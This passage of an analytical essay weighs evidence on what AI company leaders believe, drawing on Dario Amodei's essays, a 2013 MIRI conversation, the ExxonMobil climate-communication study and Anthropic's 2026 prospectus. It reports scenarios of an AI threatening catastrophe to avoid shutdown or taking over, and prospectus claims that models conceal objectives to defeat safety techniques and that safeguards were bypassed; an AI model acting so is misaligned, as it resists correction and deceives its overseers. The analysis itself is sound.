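| He claims only what he can back up | Avoid speculation about dates and dangers too |
| He means something else by the word | Describe, under another name, much of what other people call superintelligence |

### Did he hide the belief to keep readers?

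Amodei had a motive for the omission. He runs a company that sells AI and has since filed a share prospectus, and he has written that extreme futures put people off. So it helps to look at what he said before he had customers or a large audience.

In October 2013, when Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he and three others met with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who is one of the best-known proponents of the strong view. Talk of superintelligence would not have put off anyone there. MIRI (2014) published an agreed summary of the group's disagreements, in which Amodei and Yudkowsky are on opposite sides of nearly every point that names Amodei.

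Most of those points concern whether AI would go wrong rather than how powerful it could become. Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile and, once powerful enough, covers the universe with smiling faces. In the full transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei objects that this would be "a very strangely written AI", because it would have to understand people well yet have an absurdly brittle goal. Someone could share this doubt about alignment failures while expecting AI to become almost unlimited in power.

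Another exchange seems to fit RobertM's reading better. Amodei said that while people were only asking an AI questions, they could always shut it off. Yudkowsky imagined the AI replying that if they did, nanobots would consume the Earth in 19 years. Amodei said they should shut it off anyway, because believing the warning would require very high confidence in the AI's concepts, values and honesty. Someone who pictured a vastly superior mind might doubt that the switch would still work, but Amodei had limited his claim to a system that only answers questions. Elsewhere in the conversation, Yudkowsky asked why an AI bent on making paperclips would need to understand human fulfilment, and Amodei suggested that it might "win so quickly" that it wouldn't need to. So he could reason about a rapid AI takeover when somebody else proposed one, but he never said he expected it.

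The transcript is therefore mild evidence that he did not hold the strong view in 2013. It is weaker evidence about his view in 2024, because he had watched 11 more years of AI progress by then. His opinion of the public also seems to have changed. According to MIRI's summary, he said in 2013 that it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, but by 2026 he was writing about backlash.

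The bigger problem for this explanation is another footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*. In it, Amodei says that powerful AI will probably help create even more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than readers might imagine because extra intelligence brings decreasing returns. If he privately held the strong view, that footnote would be a lie and not just an omission.

Suppose an author is equally likely to be hiding the strong view or to believe in diminishing returns. An author hiding the strong view only needs to keep quiet, so perhaps 20% of such authors would also publish an argument against it. Perhaps 80% of authors who believe in diminishing returns would publish that argument. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so publication raises the probability that the author believes in diminishing returns from 50% to 80%. These percentages are guesses, but the ratio is unlikely to be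 near 1 because silence would serve an author hiding the strong view so well.

Amodei later repeated the argument in an interview, but this adds little evidence that he believes it, because an author who has published an argument will usually repeat it when asked, sincere or not. If 90% of believers and 75% of concealers would do so, the estimate rises only to about 83%. An analyst who treated the interview as independent evidence, with another likelihood ratio of 4, would reach 94%, which is too confident.

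Staff reports also count against concealment, because employees hear Amodei when he isn't addressing the public. But RobertM paraphrased these reports, and they are comparisons, so an employee who is almost certain of the strong view could truthfully call Amodei less convinced even if Amodei thought it 50% likely. RobertM also noted that no employee had come forward to contradict the claim, but employees have many reasons not to discuss their chief executive's private opinions online.

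An Anthropic employee said publicly that, as far as they knew, everything in the 2024 essay honestly reflected Amodei's beliefs. The employee put the chance of developments such as Dyson spheres within five to ten years of powerful AI at perhaps 30–40%, guessed that Amodei would put it somewhat lower, and did not think it dishonest to omit them. This suggests a milder version of the explanation, which is harder to rule out. Amodei may think the extreme outcomes are possible but not likely, and leave them out partly because they would distract newcomers.

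Another omission from the same essay shows why it is risky to infer disbelief from silence. Critics complained in 2024 that the word "extinction" did not appear on Amodei's website or Anthropic's. Yet he had told the Senate in 2023 that existential risk was a serious possibility, and had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction organised by Hendrycks's centre. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that an AI might conclude it was playing a video game and exterminate humanity to win, so he was willing to publish an idea that sounds like science fiction when it suited his subject. A more extreme account of what AI can do would also have suited a warning, but in that essay he repeated his 2024 definition of powerful AI word for word.

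### Diminishing returns to intelligence

On this explanation, Amodei expects AI to become much smarter than people but thinks other factors will limit what the extra intelligence can achieve. An AI biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to finish clinical trials. Some data don't exist until somebody runs the experiment, and laws and habits change slowly.

He gave the same reasons to Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*. He said that greater intelligence helps enormously in chess or Go, but "the real world has a lot of limiters". He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses on problems like those in biology, and he called talk of turning a moon into a computer "a little bit sensationalistic".

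He had argued in a similar way in 2013. When Yudkowsky brought up nanotechnology, Amodei said that extremely small, fast computers were not a concern, partly because of the Landauer limit, the minimum heat that a computer must give off when it erases information. Engineers could avoid the limit with "reversible" computers, which don't erase information, but they would then have to invent two difficult technologies at once, and Open Philanthropy records him saying that no work he had seen on reversible computing convinced him. He was discussing only tiny computers, and he did not say that a superintelligence would be unable to invent both technologies. But he volunteered a physical obstacle to people who would have preferred to hear that there wasn't one, long before he had a readership that he might lose.

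Critics have attacked the idea of diminishing returns to intelligence. People's brains are about the same size and use about the same power, yet some people accomplish far more than others, which suggests that there is much room above the human level. Amodei himself says in the 2024 essay that much of the progress in biology comes from a few powerful tools for measuring and altering living things. A superintelligence might invent such tools quickly, and robots could run experiments around the clock. Defenders reply that knowing the laws of physics doesn't tell anyone how a particular organism works, so even a superintelligence would have to study the organism directly.

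Even if the critics are right that Amodei's forecast is too cautious, that doesn't show he is insincere. People often overrate the obstacles they know from their own work, and Amodei was trained in biology, where he finds most of his examples. He could therefore believe the argument, though some readers found it so weak that they doubted a person of his ability could.

One remark Amodei made to Douthat does not quite fit. He said that an AI that "didn't have to care about us humans" might be able to go to Mars, fill it with automated factories and build its own society. That is close to the strong view and suggests that some of the limits he has in mind come from people rather than nature.

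### A slower future by choice

There is direct evidence that choice is part of Amodei's picture of the future. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a world in which things have gone well. In the introduction he says that many things "cannot be done without breaking laws, harming humans, or messing up society", and that an AI with good values would not want to do them. In his footnote on tameness, he says the pace he describes is probably close to the most society can absorb without extreme turbulence. He told Douthat that AI could improve society only up to a maximum rate "if we actually want to do it in a human and humane way". The 2017 remark about engineering tasks also fits, since it describes people deciding not to build the most powerful thing they can.

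This explanation also implies that Amodei should support some way of keeping to the slower pace. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* reports that he said at Davos in January 2026 that competition between countries prevents a coordinated slowdown. Zvi complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei essentially affirms his commitment to racing and rules out doing much because others will go ahead regardless. Amodei also wrote that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help.

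These positions are consistent only if he expects companies to keep improving AI quickly but society to *use* it at a pace people can tolerate. A critic of the 2024 essay pointed out that keeping to the slower pace would take a great deal of international coordination, since a government that let its AI work faster would gain an economic and military advantage. In the essay, Amodei does not say who would enforce it. So this explanation accounts for some of what he left out, but he doesn't seem to have a plan for a deliberately slow future.

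The difference between human and physical limits also matters for risk, because a hostile AI would not wait for a regulator's approval. If human choice is what keeps the future tame, it stays tame only if AI respects people's wishes. Amodei seems to accept this. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he writes that a country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He calls the risk real, though he does not regard such a choice as inevitable, or even probable from first principles.

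### A habit of claiming only what he can back up

Amodei has long preferred AI safety research that can be tested on existing systems. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk (2017) reports him saying that such work should be valuable as ordinary machine learning even to people who don't care about long-term risk, because this gives researchers a feedback loop. He also worried about the long term, fearing that researchers might have too little experience of giving AI complex goals by the time they built AGI, and he thought the danger would be greater if AGI came soon. People familiar with Anthropic also describe a culture of avoiding confident public claims about speculative matters.

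But the essays don't follow this as a strict rule. He calls the contents of *Machines of Loving Grace* "educated and useful guesses". He has said powerful AI could be one or two years away, and his 2026 list of ways AI might turn on humanity is openly speculative.

A narrower habit explains the omission better. Amodei may write mainly about the AI he expects to build in the next few years and regard later systems as someone else's responsibility. As he told Douthat, "We're not trying to solve the problem of building a Dyson swarm". According to another participant in the debate, an Anthropic employee once said that building something massively superhuman would obviously be extremely dangerous, "so don't do that". If Amodei thinks the same way, his silence about later systems is very weak evidence of what he believes they could do, because he would leave them out even if he held the strong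 view, and he could do so without deceiving anyone. But he would still owe readers an account of how AI development stops at the right point, which RobertM found missing in 2017.

### A difference over the word

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* counts a system as superintelligent if it can do everything a human mind can, but much faster, or if it combines many smaller minds into something that far outperforms any existing organisation. Millions of Nobel-level minds working at ten times human speed or more would seem to meet either definition. RobertM replied that a country of geniuses was still not what they meant by superintelligence.

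Amodei tends to avoid labels like "AGI". In *Dario on AGI*, Schacht describes an interview in which Amodei compares the term to "supercomputer". Computers got faster year after year, but there was no particular moment when they became supercomputers. Amodei thinks AI is improving in a similarly smooth way and won't stop improving when it becomes smarter than humans.

The label "superintelligence" causes confusion. Shapira, in *What Dario Amodei Misses in The Adolescence*, calls Amodei "a guy who thinks the superintelligence singularity is in the next couple years" and can't understand why he isn't more frightened. RobertM, writing within a few months of Shapira, thought Amodei didn't believe in superintelligence at all. Both had read *The Adolescence of Technology*. They disagree much less about what he expects to happen than about whether to call it superintelligence.

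But the word isn't the whole explanation, because Amodei and his critics still disagree on specific questions like how soon nanotechnology could follow powerful AI.

### What his support for export controls shows

Amodei has campaigned for strict limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. At Davos he compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Digital Watch reports. One participant in the dispute cited the campaign as evidence of his sincerity, because it had made an enemy of the Trump administration. The campaign did antagonize the administration, but the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

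His campaign is good evidence that he fears what authoritarian governments could do with powerful AI. It rules out the idea that he regards AI as an ordinary product and talks about danger only for effect. But it hardly helps in choosing among the five explanations, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1. He would probably favour the controls whether or not he held the strong view, since a country of geniuses controlled by a dictator would be frightening even if intelligence had sharply diminishing returns.

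Amodei's fear of misuse also doesn't show that he dismisses the danger of AI escaping human control. People who worry more about one of these dangers usually worry more about the other too. Some participants reasoned that if he attributes more of the total risk to misuse, he must attribute less to misaligned AI, but this assumes the total is fixed.

### How the crux changes

Amodei's belief in diminishing returns is the best-supported explanation, because he has stated it more than once and has argued along similar lines since 2013. A preference for a humane pace probably explains another part of the omission. His dislike of science fiction accounts for the tone, and may be why he doesn't discuss extreme outcomes that he considers possible but unlikely. He may also have a habit of writing only about the AI he plans to build. The evidence counts most heavily against the claims that he expects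 AI to stop at the human level, or that he is sure of the strong view and has hidden it.

An analyst listing Amodei's cruxes would write something different under each of the surviving explanations.

- **Diminishing returns.** The crux is how far experiments, data and institutions limit what extra intelligence can achieve. If AI systems began to solve problems in biology with a hundredth of the usual experiments, he should expect faster and more dangerous change, and might give up his preference for narrow rules.
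- **A slower future by choice.** The crux is whether people can keep to a tolerable pace while rivals compete. Evidence that governments were letting AI run ahead of every safeguard should move him more than any discovery about intelligence.
- **Writing only about what he plans to build.** The crux is whether Anthropic can recognise a safe stopping point and stay there. Arguments about distant superintelligence would leave him unmoved, but a model that passed the point unnoticed should change his mind.
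- **Keeping readers, in the milder form.** The likely outcomes determine his recommendations, and the extreme ones are a secondary concern. He would change course if they came to seem much more probable.

If Amodei held the strong view and was hiding it, his recommendations would probably depend mainly on whether a cautious company has to be among the first to build superintelligence, and no evidence about slow experiments would change them.

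It could help to separate these explanations if we asked Amodei how long a country of geniuses that cared nothing for laws or people would need to develop advanced nanotechnology. If he answered "decades", he would see nature as the main constraint. If he answered "a year or two", the tame future in *Machines of Loving Grace* would depend almost entirely on human choice and on AI that respects it.

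## Comparing what a company tells investors, employees and the public

Amodei's 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky was useful because Yudkowsky wanted to hear different things than the essays' readers did. Analysts can likewise compare a company's advertisements, investor filings and staff memos. If the company tells one group that a danger is real and another that nobody knows whether it is, it has probably tailored at least one of those messages.

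### ExxonMobil's documents on climate change

The best-known study of this kind is about ExxonMobil, the oil company formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999. Journalists had published internal papers from decades earlier in which Exxon's scientists discussed global warming. ExxonMobil answered that its critics had cherry-picked their quotations, released some of the papers itself, and told people to read them all "and make up your own mind".

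For *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) gathered 187 documents, including internal papers, research that ExxonMobil had listed in its defence, and "advertorials" from The New York Times, which are paid advertisements laid out like opinion articles. They recorded whether each document accepted that people were warming the planet, expressed doubt about this, did both, or took no position. One of them coded every document. As a check, both separately coded a random sample of 36, and they agreed on the overall position of 89% of these.

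Doubt about global warming was reasonable in 1980, so Supran and Oreskes also needed a way to avoid counting ordinary scientific caution as deception. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, concluded in 1990 that warming was real and in 1995 that people were contributing to it. Supran and Oreskes treated doubt on each point as reasonable until the year the panel reached its conclusion.

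| Kind of document | Documents | Taking a position | Share of those that accept human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed research | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and conference papers | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed only doubt. One from 1997, shortly before governments negotiated the Kyoto agreement on emissions, called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the company's scientists published research that contradicted advertorials from the same years.

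If governments restrict emissions, oil companies may be left with reserves they can't sell. The study also found that twenty-four of the documents discussed this risk, sometimes with figures, but none of the advertorials did. This is weaker evidence of an intent to mislead than the doubt about the science, because few newspaper readers would expect an advertisement to discuss the value of oil reserves.

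The figure of 80% for internal papers depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 17% of the internal papers that took a position simply accepted human-caused warming, while 61% both accepted and doubted it. Nearly all of them date from before 1990, and their authors typically thought that carbon dioxide would warm the planet but that nobody could detect the warming yet. Supran and Oreskes therefore found that the company discussed both sides internally but gave newspaper readers only one, and that it went on doing so after scientists had settled the main questions. They did not find that executives were certain in private while expressing doubt in public.

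### The company's objections

Vijay Swarup, a vice president of ExxonMobil, published a criticism of the study. Supran and Oreskes (2020) report and answer his objections in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*.

Swarup said that Supran and Oreskes had looked at less than 3% of the available advertorials. They replied that at most 4% of ExxonMobil's advertorials took any position on climate change, since most were about other subjects. For *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), they searched for any they had missed and examined 1,448 advertisements. Among those from 1989 to 2004, 39 took a position, of which 72% expressed only doubt and 21% accepted human-caused warming. This split is a little less lopsided than the original result.

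Swarup's other objection, that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999, matters more to anyone trying to infer beliefs. Exxon wrote most of the internal papers, while Mobil placed the advertorials that appeared before the merger. If Exxon knew something and Mobil denied it, neither company contradicted itself.

The authors answered with documents from Mobil. In a 1983 status report, Mobil's staff wrote that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet and might eventually flood coastal cities, though they noted considerable uncertainty. In 1995, Mobil helped write an industry primer that rejected climate sceptics' arguments. Two years later, its advertorials called the science too uncertain. In 2000, the merged company ran its own advertorials casting doubt on climate science. The objection weakens the comparison for the years before the merger, but it doesn't clear either Mobil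 or ExxonMobil.

ExxonMobil also paid Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in this kind of analysis, for a critical review of the study. Supran and Oreskes complain that Swarup cited her review without disclosing the payment. The payment is a good reason to check her arguments, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Supran and Oreskes also have interests, since a Rockefeller family foundation helped to fund the original study and they have earned speaking fees from it.

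### What carries over to AI companies

The study suggests that analysts compare statements on the same question from roughly the same years, and check that the same organisation issued them. They should count documents that take no position separately from those that express doubt. They also need to know what a reasonable person could have doubted at the time.

That last condition is harder to meet for AI. By 1997 scientists had agreed that people were warming the planet, so an analyst could compare the advertorials with an established finding. Nobody has established how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe, so a company hasn't necessarily misled either group if it tells investors that a disaster "may" happen and tells engineers that one is quite likely.

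People in the same company can also sincerely disagree, so a gap between a research chemist's documents and an advertising manager's doesn't prove that either of them was insincere. It helps to know whether the people who approved the public message had seen the private one. At Exxon, a company scientist showed projections of warming to the management committee in 1978, so the warnings had reached top management.

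Oil companies and AI companies also have different incentives. Climate change was bad news for an oil company whichever audience it was addressing. But a warning about AI can also advertise the product's power, so an analyst can't assume that an AI company always wants to play down the danger.

### Why an American prospectus is full of warnings

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales. The filing includes a prospectus, which describes the company to potential investors. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages are about risks. SpaceX, an AI rival, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them.

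Most of those pages have little to do with superintelligence. Anthropic warns that it may lose important staff or one of its few large customers, run short of computing power, or face local opposition to its data centres. Its unusual ownership and its lawsuit against the Pentagon also add pages. The length of the section is therefore poor evidence of how much Anthropic's leaders fear their own technology.

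The law explains much of the rest. SEC rules require the company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky. A fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the filing misstated a material fact or left out one it should have included, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. They can also sue the directors and the banks that handled the sale, who are liable unless they can show they took reasonable care.

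Warnings are also a legal defence. Courts are less likely to find a hopeful forecast misleading if the company put specific warnings beside it. In 1995 Congress gave companies further protection for their forecasts, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, so a company in Anthropic's position relies more on its warnings.

Lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of, because leaving one out may cost the company billions if it later materialises, and nobody sues over a warning that never comes true. The SEC discourages generic warnings, but this pressure is much weaker than the fear of a lawsuit.

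Suppose that 95% of AI companies whose leaders take human extinction seriously would mention it in a prospectus, and that 80% of those whose leaders think it far-fetched would mention it too, because employees have talked about it publicly and the lawyers want to be safe. The likelihood ratio for a mention is about 1.2, so a reader who starts out 50% confident that a company's leaders take extinction seriously should move only to 54%. Silence would be much more informative, because its ratio of 5/20 would lower the reader's estimate from 50% to 20%.

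When a company addresses investors, leaving alignment out is more informative than mentioning it, because investors might sue a company that doesn't raise the subject. We found the opposite for Vera's plan, because the ministry might lose interest in her if she does raise it.

The State of AI, a news site, argues instead that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" for years because it helped the company stand out, but that a prospectus is a legal representation of what managers believe could go wrong. By contrast, DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) says that the warning appears because securities law requires it. Both have a point. Liability makes statements about past events more credible because inventing facts becomes dangerous, but it doesn't deter a company from listing something that might happen.

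Statements of opinion are somewhere in between. In a 2015 case about the company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an opinion in such a filing if the company didn't really hold it, or left out facts that undermined it. Anthropic writes that it believes AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment". It probably does, but nearly any AI company would write the same sentence, so it does little to distinguish Anthropic from its rivals.

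Warnings about AI have become common in other companies' filings. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies that file with the SEC. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies wrote mostly about legal and competitive risks, and many of the passages were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risks. Some companies had probably begun to use AI in those years, and others may have copied their competitors' wording. As with the European governments' AI strategies, unusual details show more about a company's beliefs than common warnings do.

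### The warning about humanity

One sentence in the prospectus received most of the attention. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it as saying that concerns "have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that, without appropriate safeguards, sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

Anthropic doesn't say who inside the company raised the concerns, or whether its leaders share them. The sentence would be true even if only a few researchers were worried and every director dismissed their concerns. Leaving it out would also have been awkward, because Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). An investor who lost money after an AI disaster could have cited that figure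 in court and asked why the prospectus did not mention the danger.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the sentence's mildness reveals something about Anthropic's intentions. He complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as ordinary engineering. In his view, Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, so it plays down the danger "quite a lot".

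He is probably right that the tone is milder than Amodei's when he speaks in public. "Concerns have been raised" is much weaker than a 10–25% chance of destroying humanity. But the two statements don't contradict each other, whereas ExxonMobil's advertorials contradicted its research papers. Lawyers also have reasons to avoid a number, since the company might have to defend it. The mildness is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders are less worried than they say elsewhere, and better evidence that they didn't want to alarm investors or that their lawyers wrote the sentence.

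The prospectus also contains a letter from the founders, who had more freedom to choose their words. They write that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", and that anything so powerful can be used for good or ill. They say Anthropic was founded in large part to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. A founder who cared only about money could have written the same letter, because it presents the danger as proof of the product's power and the company as the responsible choice. Ortutay observes that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point.

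The share sale fits that interpretation. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, as DMNews reports. The shares closed 17% above that price on 19 November, their first day of trading. They might have sold for more without the warnings, but investors can't have been very frightened, so it is hard to treat the sentence as a statement against interest.

Anthropic's legal structure is somewhat better evidence of its founders' concerns than the letter is. The company's charter commits it to the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and its directors must balance this against profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Founders who wanted only to get rich would have little reason to accept these limits. But the founders gave up less control than these limits suggest. They keep 50.1% of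 the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

### Passages that deserve more weight

An analyst should give more weight to passages that report past events, especially if they give customers a reason to leave. Anthropic's prospectus has several such passages.

- The company writes that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people who want to develop chemical or biological weapons.
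- It says that people have already got around its safeguards and may do so again.
- It says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work that is supposed to make later models safe.
- It says that its models have become better at defeating some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. It warns that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

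The law makes such statements more believable. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Companies therefore have a strong reason to write "have been" when it is true and almost none when it is false. If 70% of companies whose safeguards had failed would admit it, and 2% of the others would write the same thing, the admission would be 35 times as likely from a company whose safeguards had failed. Reading it would raise a 50% estimate that they had failed to 97%.

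But each passage is strong evidence only for what it reports. Failed safeguards, for example, don't show whether the leadership expects to fix them or expects a disaster. The passage about measurement is the most useful for a list of cruxes. If Amodei is relying on Anthropic to recognise a safe stopping point, as one explanation of his essays suggests, his plan needs a reliable way to tell whether a model is aligned. Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that this may get harder as models improve.

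Anthropic also writes that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This is more specific than the sentence about humanity, and insurers could dispute it. But it still describes only what might happen, and a cautious lawyer at a much less worried company could have written it.

### How one paragraph changed in two weeks

Anthropic amended the prospectus twice before it sold any shares. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of a paragraph about a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress (two years' worth of improvement in one), AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely.

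| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to notice one until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
| 10 November | It had decided that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. |

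Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported the change of 2 November along with the quarter's financial results, which were the main reason for that amendment. In a week, Anthropic had gone from a general warning about what it might fail to notice to an admission that it had failed. The November sentence depended on a particular event, whereas the lawyers could have written the October one without knowing anything about Anthropic's research.

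The final version is strong evidence that Anthropic expects AI to double the pace of progress, because falsely telling investors that it had reached this conclusion would have been risky. The statement isn't really against the company's interest, though, since investors may welcome the news that its research is speeding up. Anthropic also doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects beyond a doubling, or when. An analyst can record the expectation with some confidence but should leave the size and date blank.

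On 9 November, the day before the final version, Anthropic published a safety document about its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. Zinner points out that this document is about a single model, while the one for investors is about where the company's research is going, so both can be true. The difference between them doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic told customers one thing and investors another.

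Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Two days without a press release is very weak evidence that the company hoped few people would notice, because anyone can read the prospectus, the law gave Anthropic a reason to update it quickly, and the company had promised to publish more about acceleration soon.

A better example of a difference between audiences comes from August, when Anthropic said in a public risk report that its leading indicators suggested an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which had seen the full version, calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97 and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic's statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to the threshold. METR also reported that most of the relevant researchers,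 both its own and Anthropic's, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July, which matched the public report's overall conclusion.

Anthropic said it had removed material from public versions because the material could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic also let METR read the full report, which makes this explanation more believable, since a company hiding a number from the public would be taking a risk by showing it to an outside critic.

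### Employees as readers

Companies also have to persuade their employees, and AI researchers with strong views about safety or openness can easily find another job. OpenAI's founders discussed this by email in January 2016, a few weeks after they announced OpenAI as a nonprofit whose researchers would be strongly encouraged to publish their work. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to Elon Musk and other founders that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right approach in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk had sued it for abandoning its mission.

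The email shows that OpenAI intended its promise of openness partly for future employees. It also shows that Sutskever didn't regard open publication as a permanent principle, which an outsider couldn't have learned from the public announcement. An analyst who had listed "AI research should be open" as one of OpenAI's cruxes would have to rank it lower or remove it.

The same email makes it harder to conclude that the whole mission was a recruiting device. Sutskever wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it. He was writing privately to people who already agreed with him, so he had little need to say this for show. He seems to have believed in sharing the benefits and to have seen sharing the science as a policy that would be useful for a few years.

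People who publish private papers usually want to prove something. OpenAI published this email because it suggested that Musk had known about the plan and accepted it. Journalists chose many of the Exxon papers, and the company added others that it thought would help its case. A few emails selected this way can be reliable evidence that somebody wrote a particular sentence, but they don't show what the organisation usually said in private.

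In July 2025 WIRED reported on a leaked memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it, but argued that staying at the frontier of AI would be much harder without the money. Many employees had joined because of the company's values, so the admission was likely to lose him some goodwill. But they would have found out about the investment anyway, and he had to give them some explanation.

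He gave staff much the same reason that Anthropic later gave investors. According to Mowshowitz, the company says in the prospectus that it plans to use AI to improve AI and will lose to its rivals if it fails. In its public safety policy, Anthropic lists measures it would like the whole industry to adopt, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Employees who joined for the mission, shareholders who want profits and members of the public who want caution have all heard that the company must keep up with its rivals.

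This consistency is evidence that the belief is sincere, though each group also had a reason to welcome or at least accept it. Shareholders prefer a company that won't slow down alone, and employees and the public can use the argument to excuse conduct they might otherwise criticise. Still, an analyst can list "a careful company has to stay at the frontier" as one of Anthropic's cruxes with more confidence than anything in the founders' letter.

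### What employees say for themselves

Surveys can also record employees' own opinions without review by the company's lawyers. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Anthropic reported that 91% of the staff who responded to a survey in August expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The result fits what Amodei tells the public about powerful AI, and suggests that his staff don't regard his statements as marketing.

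The survey is weaker evidence that the staff are right, because people who expect AI to achieve great things are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. It also covers only those who answered. If half the staff had responded, the share of all employees who held this view could be from about 46% to 96%, depending on what the others thought. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but people who doubted the company's forecasts may have been less keen to respond.

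A question about Nobel-level discoveries also doesn't measure fear. An employee who expects AI to make such a discovery in 2029 could also expect a catastrophe, or could think the risk of one is negligible. For evidence of what employees believe about the danger, we have to rely on individuals who have spoken publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gave a personal estimate in September 2026 of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk. He still works there, and such an estimate from a senior safety researcher is inconvenient for a company about to sell shares, so it is much better evidence of his beliefs than the prospectus is of the directors' beliefs.

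Another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned that month and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Giving up his job made his fear more believable. The State of AI reports that he had joined earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. It also reports that he described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are advancing. Since he was leaving in protest, he had little reason to call his former colleagues sincere unless he believed it. His account also supports the idea that competition drives the company's decisions.

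A month after Hubinger and Coxon had spoken in their own names, Anthropic could hardly have told investors that nobody inside the company was worried. The phrase "within our organization" may reflect little more than this, and it adds almost nothing to what the two men had already said.

Two researchers and a chief executive are not a representative sample of Anthropic's staff. An employee who puts the risk at 1% has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to report it, so the published figures may be higher than the average inside the company. But employees more frightened than Hubinger may also be keeping quiet, because they own shares, want to keep their jobs or think they can do more good from inside.

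## Learning what the author thinks may be left out

Hubinger and Coxon stated their fears in public, but colleagues who share those fears may think it reasonable to keep quiet. How much we can infer from an author's silence depends on the rule they follow about what to disclose.

Suppose Vera and a rival author, Omar, each send the ministry a plan that doesn't mention the danger of AI escaping human control. Vera thinks she may leave out anything that would put the minister off, as long as she says nothing false. Omar has written that an adviser who hides such a danger is lying. His silence is strong evidence that he doesn't take the danger seriously, because if he did, he would be breaking his own rule. Vera's silence is almost no evidence, because she would probably leave the danger out whatever she believed.

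People who worry about AI have argued at length over whether Vera's rule or Omar's is better. In those arguments, many have explained when they would keep quiet and why.

### The case for full candour

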